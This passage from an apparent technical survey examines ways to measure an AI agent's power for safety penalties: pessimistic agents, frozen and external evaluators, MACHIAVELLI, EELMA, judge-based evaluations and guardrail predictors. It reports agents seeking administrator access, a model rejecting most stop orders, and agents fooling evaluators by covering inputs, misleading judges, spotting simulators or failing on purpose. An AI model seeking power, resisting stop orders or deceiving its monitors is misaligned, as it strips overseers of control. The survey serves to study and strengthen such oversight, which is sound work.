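2. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen number β.
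3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is as high as possible.
4. It also draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If this suggests that the mentor would do sufficiently better, or if the agent's own best worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the next action.

For example, an agent might give an 80% chance to a model in which copying a folder is worth 1, and a 20% chance to a model in which it is worth 0.5. Retyping the settings by hand is worth 0.7 in both models. An agent that maximizes expected reward copies the folder, since the expected reward of copying is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.9. With β = 0.75, the pessimistic agent considers only the first model and also copies the folder. With β = 0.9, it considers both models and retypes the settings.

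This agent is pessimistic about its task reward, which is the right direction to err, and it doesn't measure power. It can still avoid gaining power because it becomes reluctant to cause anything that has never happened before. For an event such as "the agent obtains administrator rights", some model in its collection matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event occurs, every observation fits this model as well as it fits the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays on the list, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor.

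Cohen and Hutter prove that

probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to this catastrophic model. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action can raise the probability of both the true model and its catastrophic copy, so a lower β may be enough afterwards. The guarantee covers one event at a time. For several events, designers would have to add up the possible failure probabilities.

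The agent needs only one of its models to recognize that it has gained administrator rights and predict disaster, even if none of them explains what those rights do. An ordinary ensemble does need a model that explains them, since networks trained on the same uneventful records otherwise have no particular reason to predict disaster. But the agent is just as cautious about harmless novelties, such as opening a new type of file.

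In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. The agent also does more than imitate the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions and one yields more reward, the agent learns to choose that action more often.

The proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, that the true reward always stays above some fixed positive number, and that the agent's models allow enough computation to recognize the event. The general version of the agent takes too much computation to run. Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal for practical systems to approximate, but the guarantee doesn't necessarily hold for an approximation. More pessimism isn't always better. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible return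 did more harm than good.

The mentor must also avoid the event, because the theorem protects only against events that have never happened. If the mentor logs in to the cloud account once to check a bill, the theorem no longer covers "somebody logs in". It can still cover a more specific event, such as "somebody logs in and deletes the backups", but the catastrophic model for that event may start with a lower probability and so require a higher β.

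## Frozen and external evaluators

Cautious estimates raise the penalty where the agent is uncertain, but they still come from the agent's own learning. Designers could instead stop updating the estimator before the agent trains against it (a frozen evaluator), or build and train one separately (an external evaluator). A frozen evaluator can't account for skills that the agent acquires later, and an external one has to estimate what another system can do.

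### Four arrangements

The table compares four ways of arranging the measurement and shows which of the three routes of influence (training data, inputs and stored parameters) each one blocks.

| Arrangement | Data it needs | Influence it blocks | How it ages | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own estimator, still learning | The agent's experience | None | Picks up new skills, but keeps errors about things the agent never tries | An update for each auxiliary goal at every step |
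| Frozen copy | Experience from before the freeze | Training data, and parameters if the agent can't reach the file | Errors stay, and later skills and places are missing | Two lookups per goal |
| Separately trained model | Labeled examples, or records of other agents | The same, until somebody retrains it on this agent's records | Loses accuracy as the agent or its workplace departs from the examples | At least one model call per action |
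| Outside simulator or judge | Simulator: copies of the agent and its surroundings. Judge: transcripts, and human labels to check its scores | Training data and parameters | Simulator: falls behind a changing workplace. Judge: can score each new version of the agent | Simulator: many runs per action. Judge: a model call per transcript, plus human time |

An agent's influence over an evaluator is hardest to prevent when it acts through the evaluator's inputs. An agent can cover the camera that feeds a frozen network, or write a misleading explanation for a judge to read. Testers control the inputs in a simulator, but an agent that recognizes the simulator may behave differently there.

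### What a frozen evaluator misses

Suppose engineers freeze an estimator when the agent succeeds with a database tool 10% of the time, and further training raises this to 90%. For an auxiliary goal that requires the tool, getting access now raises the agent's real attainable utility by 0.9, but the frozen estimator still predicts an increase of 0.1. If access is worth 0.5 in task reward and λ = 1, the agent scores 0.4 for taking it, whereas an accurate estimate would give −0.4.

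An agent that trains long enough against a frozen estimator, as in SafeLife, will tend to find mistakes like this one. In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, this process can reinforce itself, because with a fixed verifier, part of the pressure toward wrong answers grows with the share of accepted answers that are already wrong.

Engineers could refresh the frozen copy every week, but using the agent's own records gives the agent a new chance to influence the estimate. Records of tasks that people chose would be safer. Either way, the agent may gain power between refreshes, and a stepwise penalty won't apply to that gain afterwards.

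Another option is to keep the evaluator's parameters fixed and correct its predictions with real outcomes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes two such systems for automated AI research that use a frozen language model to predict the results of experiments. One of them, WMRL, rescales the predictions at every training step with a curve that it fits to real results. The curve always rises, so it can't change the order of the predictions. If an evaluator gives the same score to a folder with a credential and a folder without one, their scores will still be equal after rescaling.

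The paper's own system instead runs a few of the proposals with the highest predicted results and adds the outcomes to the records the frozen model reads. The equivalent for a power penalty would be to check the plans that score best after the penalty, whose penalties are most likely to be underestimated. This corrects errors in ranking as well as in scale, but the agent again affects which data the evaluator receives.

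An estimate can also go out of date while the AI stays the same. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI that can only give advice. The variable ε is the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice:

ε next round = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

Here η measures how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. With η = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a share of 5% at deployment grows to 41% after ten rounds and 80% after fifty. A measurement taken only at deployment would be far too low a few weeks later.

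Lengthening a test helps only if it becomes long enough for the adviser to build reliance. In Oberman's worked example, the optimal adviser never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Checking each message separately may not help, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway.

### Judging one agent by another's abilities

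An external evaluator must predict what this particular agent could do with, say, a new tool. If it answers by working out what it could do itself in the agent's place, it measures its own abilities. Suppose the chances of achieving some goal are as follows:

| Who pursues the goal | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker evaluator | 5% | 10% | 0.05 |
| The agent | 20% | 80% | **0.60** |
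| A stronger evaluator | 95% | 99% | 0.04 |

The stronger evaluator underestimates the gain as badly as the weaker one, because it could achieve the goal without the tool. Full-information power underestimates the gain for the same reason.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, demonstrated a similar mismatch with agents that share a simulated kitchen. They rewarded the first agent partly for how well the next one could do afterwards. They estimated this either from value functions that the designers supplied for the next agent, or by assuming that it had the same abilities as the first. Both methods worked equally well when the agents did have the same abilities, and the first agent learned to close the fridge so that the ingredients wouldn't spoil. When abilities differed, the supplied value functions sometimes protected the next agent better. The experiments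 assume that these value functions are already known, but obtaining them is the hard part for an evaluator of a new AI agent.

A more capable evaluator is better at coming up with things to test. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that the developers of Petri, an automated auditing tool, found that the auditor model's capability limited how effective it was. But even a very capable auditor has to find out from the agent whether the agent has memorized a particular password.

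Watching an agent's ordinary behavior takes less effort than questioning it through chosen goals, as Richens and colleagues do, but it reveals less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what an observer can infer about an agent's behavior in a new environment from its choices in an old one, when the observer can't see the agent's internal model. In general, the observer can only put bounds on that behavior. For example, two website agents might make identical edits for months even though only one knows what a cloud credential is for. Even a more intelligent evaluator couldn't use those edits alone to determine which one knows.

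### Letting the agent try

The most direct remedy is to give the agent the auxiliary goals and see what it achieves. A tester can give a language-model agent a new goal by writing it in the prompt, so Daniel Filan's worry that a trained system has no way to take in a new goal doesn't apply to these agents.

To estimate how much an action changes the agent's realized power, a tester would give the same goal to two copies of the agent, one starting after the action and the other after the agent has done nothing, and compare their success rates. With thirty goals and twenty runs per goal for each copy, testing one action takes 1,200 runs. If the action has no effect and the success rate is 50%, the two success rates for each goal will still differ by about 0.13 on average by chance. Reducing that difference to 0.01 would take about 192,000 runs.

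Running this test for every action would take far too many resources, but testers could check a sample of actions, or run it only when the agent asks for a new permission. The result is a lower bound on what the agent could do, because the agent may fail on purpose and the simulator may leave out things it could reach in reality, such as an account that a stolen credential opens.

### Power in the MACHIAVELLI games

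MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, is the longest-running attempt to score an agent's power from outside. It contains 134 story-based text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player picks actions from a menu. Labels record the effects of each choice on physical conditions, money, well-being and social influence. An agent's power score is the sum of these four effects over a game, averaged over many games. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that in the original study, agents trained only for reward achieved the most goals and behaved the least ethically.

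Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained separate classifiers on the labels and used them to steer finished agents in ten games that the classifiers had never seen. At each choice, the program mixed two sets of probabilities, one from the agent's Q-values and one from a classifier. They also tested an older method from the benchmark, the "artificial conscience". It trains a new agent and lowers the Q-value of any action for which a fixed classifier predicts too much harm or power:

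adjusted Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − λ, if the classifier's score for a is above a threshold

This is close to a power penalty from a frozen external evaluator, although it also covers immoral and harmful acts. The power scores below come from the benchmark's labels, so they are an independent check on the classifiers.

| Agent | Share of available points | Power score (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 |
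| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 164 |
| Trained with the artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 |
| Trained agent and classifier, equal weight | 15.6% | 96 |
| Classifier alone | 11.9% | 88 |
| Choices based on the true labels | 13.1% | 89 |

The artificial conscience removed most of the excess power and kept 93% of the points, the most encouraging result for this arrangement. But these agents trained for only 50,000 steps and could only choose from a menu, so they had little opportunity to exploit the classifier. Results also varied widely between games. For the agent trained only for points, the standard deviation of each kind of power was about as large as its mean.

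The last two rows average total power over agents that each minimized only one of its four kinds, which makes the classifiers and the true labels look equally good. On the kind each agent was minimizing, the score averaged 82 with the classifiers and 47 with the true labels. Errors in the classifiers probably explain much of that gap. Across the four kinds of power, they classified 87% to 90% of choices correctly and found 85% to 89% of the choices that involved power. But such choices were rare, and the reported scores imply that only 11% to 30% of the choices they flagged actually involved power. Mujtaba and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed cases, which is reasonable in a game but would make a power penalty discourage a lot of harmless work.

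The classifiers, like any accurate power evaluator, can also steer an agent toward power. When the researchers reversed the direction of steering for agents with an artificial conscience, the average power score rose to 114.

MACHIAVELLI defines power as the ability to influence the world, but its labels record the influence a player exerts. A character who inherits a kingdom and then does nothing would score low in every later scene. The benchmark therefore measures how much power an agent uses more than how much it holds.

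### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* comes closer to measuring ability. Its method, EELMA, converts text records of what an agent saw and did into lists of numbers, then trains networks to tell real later observations from ones taken from other runs. It estimates how much information the agent's action carries about the future by comparing how well the networks do this with and without the action. In text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values.

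The paper then tested whether EELMA could detect a gain in access. In a simulated shop's administration site, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do its work. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Without any input marking logins as important, EELMA gave an average estimate of 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second number gives some idea of the estimation error.

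In this environment, the method would have done what the penalty in the credential example failed to do. But it needs records of the agent using its new access. If every run ended when the agent copied a password, the estimator would have no evidence of what the password let the agent do.

EELMA measures "effective" empowerment, which depends on the agent's current policy. Suppose an agent could open any of ten doors but always opens the same one. Its possible empowerment is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, but its effective empowerment is zero, because an action that never varies carries no information. An agent that consistently refrained from using its power would therefore look powerless.

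The estimator also overrated the empowerment of smaller models in a customer-service test, because they invented many invalid tool calls and received a variety of error messages. In another test, 40% of one model's runs left the simulated Reddit for real websites, which raised its estimated empowerment. The paper treats this as inflation because the model failed its tasks. For a safety monitor, though, a high score seems about right, because the agent had reached the live internet.

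For web browsing, training the estimator added about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs, and about half of the data was enough for stable estimates.

### Judges that look for power-seeking

Most current evaluations use a language model to judge whether an agent sought power, rather than measuring how much power it has. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models control of a Linux system and ten maintenance tasks in a row. Each model repeated the sequence ten times under each of four conditions, with or without a threat of termination and with or without a warning about shortcuts, for 2,800 tasks in all. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the commands and the agent's stated reasoning to look for actions that went beyond the task, such as adding the agent's own key to an administrator account.

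| Judge's verdict | Humans agreed | Humans disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (51 tasks) | 40 | 11 |
| Harmless (2,749 tasks) | All that they checked | None found |

The researchers corrected the rates for false alarms:

corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the corrected figures ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge also flagged all 40 runs in which the prompt told a model to seek power, so it can detect blatant cases, but it may have missed subtle ones. Humans checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had labeled harmless and assumed the rest were harmless. If the judge had missed 1% of them, the total number of cases would rise from 40 to about 67.

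The correction also applies the same false-alarm rate to every model, although Azarm and colleagues think many of the Gemini flags reflect confusion. Gemini often started tasks that nobody had assigned yet, because the task names were visible to it in a queue.

The definition of power-seeking matters at least as much as the judge's accuracy. The study's definition includes resisting termination, but the researchers scored refusals of a stop order separately. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of security alerts that told it to abandon its work, usually because it took them for attempts at manipulation. These refusals don't count toward its power-seeking rate of 1.0%. The researchers also told the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. An AUP penalty would depend on how those rights changed what the agent could do, even where using them was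 standard practice.

The judge in *Cortex* (2026) rates written answers from 1 to 4 by how much desire for power they express, which is even further from measuring ability. A model that disclaims any interest in power gets the lowest score, whatever it can do.

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers describe a scenario in plain language, an auditor model plays it out with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. The Decoder reports that power-seeking is one of the dimensions scored. The pilot study covered 14 models and 111 scenarios.

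*When No Benchmark Exists* cites another finding from Petri's developers, that absolute scores change with the mix of scenarios while comparisons between models remain informative. Those comparisons are enough to rank two models, but a penalty subtracts the score from a reward, so it depends on the score's absolute size.

Judges also disagree with one another. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compared three models' scores for the same transcripts. Their agreement was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The comparison did not include power-seeking. Two of the judges ranked transcripts very similarly, with correlations of about 0.9, though shared errors could explain part of that.

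Models used as judges sometimes refuse to give a rating. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused to rate 126 of 893 audit transcripts, mostly ones about weapons and hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused nine. The judges were rating the auditor's messages, but a power evaluator could likewise refuse to score the most dangerous cases. If the penalty program treated a missing score as zero, it would apply no penalty in those cases.

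### Predictors without goals of their own

People would also have to trust a highly capable evaluator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but pursues no goals in the world. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action leads to harm and reject the action if that probability is too high. It would also reject questions whose premise is almost impossible, because probabilities conditional on such a premise are unreliable. An agent that never takes the no-op has the same problem when it estimates what would happen if it did.

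*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the idea with a rule that looks a good deal like AUP. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too far above their level if the system abstained:

log-odds of harm after answering − log-odds of harm after abstaining ≥ α

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 3%, a change of 1.12 in log-odds. It allows one that raises the risk from 50% to 60%, a change of 0.41. If the same probabilities were attainable utilities, AUP would measure the second change as five times as large as the first. Since abstaining can be dangerous too, the paper notes that an agent would need a conservative default action instead.

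*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested guardrails in a simple simulated choice problem where a bad choice could end in death. Many deaths still occurred even with a guardrail given the true risks, when it allowed risks of up to 10% per action. These risks accumulate, so an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one disaster.

A more realistic guardrail used the highest risk that any sufficiently plausible theory predicted. It tended to overestimate harm, as intended, but with a setting that included fewer theories, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that were harmful half the time. An evaluator can therefore overestimate the risk of most actions and still underestimate it for the most dangerous ones.

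All three proposals predict harm. To measure power with them, designers would have to think of a specific event in advance, such as "the agent obtains administrator rights", and define it as harmful.

SafeMCP, Wang and colleagues' system for withholding tools from language-model agents, uses a separately trained predictor. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first to predict what each tool call leads to, then to reason about safety from 2,000 examples, and finally through reinforcement learning. For much of the data, they altered records of harmless work at key points so that the agent sought more power. On ToolEmu, a test with simulated tools, SafeMCP raised a GPT-4o agent's safety rate from 0.42 to 0.99 but lowered its usefulness from 0.25 to 0.22. On another test, AgentHarm, skipping the first stage of training raised the harm score from 0.19 to 0.26, so learning to predict consequences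 seems to have helped.

The training data included tools from both tests, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar tools. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that moving to new domains without much local data remains an open problem. Their definition of power also depends only on which tools are available, so under it a clumsy agent and an expert with the same tools are equally powerful.

### Measuring human power instead

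In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) describe an AI that computes how much power people have, rather than how much it has itself, and tries to increase people's power.

For each person and each possible goal, the AI calculates C, the discounted probability that the person would reach the goal. A person's power in bits is then:

power = log₂(sum over goals of C²)

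Squaring C makes reliable options count for more. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 · 1/4) = 0 bits.

The formula for a whole population strongly favors equality. With its inequality setting at 1, the total for people with powers I₁, I₂ and so on is −log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + …). Two people with 5 bits of power each have a total of 4, but if one has 10 bits and the other has none, the total is about zero.

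Heitzig and Potham (2025) calculate two values for every human goal, a step that would also be useful for AI agents. The first is what the person expects to achieve, which the AI uses to predict what the person will do. The second is how well that behavior would work according to the AI's model, and only this one counts as power. This second value is an outside estimate of realized power that accounts for how the person's mistaken beliefs affect their behavior, but doesn't rely on those beliefs to score it.

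To apply this to an AI agent, an evaluator would again need knowledge of that particular agent, in this case a model of how it behaves under each goal. In the original setting, the AI also computes human power from its own world model. If the model omits a fire exit that people use, blocking the exit doesn't reduce their computed power. Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation and experiments to a companion paper.

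Measuring human power cannot replace measuring the AI's own power. An agent that secretly rents a server gains power even if everybody can still achieve the same goals as before. An earthquake can also reduce human power without any AI gaining power.

### A missing comparison

No published study appears to compare an agent's own estimate of its power with an outside estimate for the same agent. The EELMA tests compared an outside estimate with exact values but didn't collect the agents' own estimates. The predictions that Kaddour and colleagues studied came from another copy of the same model, which may well share its errors.

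The shop with the hidden password would be a good first test. Researchers could ask the agent, before and after it logs in, to estimate its chance of completing each of thirty other tasks on the site. A different model would read the transcript and make the same estimates, and the researchers would then run the agent on all thirty tasks, both logged out and logged in. They should repeat the test with a password that the agent has copied but doesn't yet know how to use. Here the agent would probably report no gain, and the outside model would notice one only if it recognized the password and correctly judged whether the agent would learn to use it.
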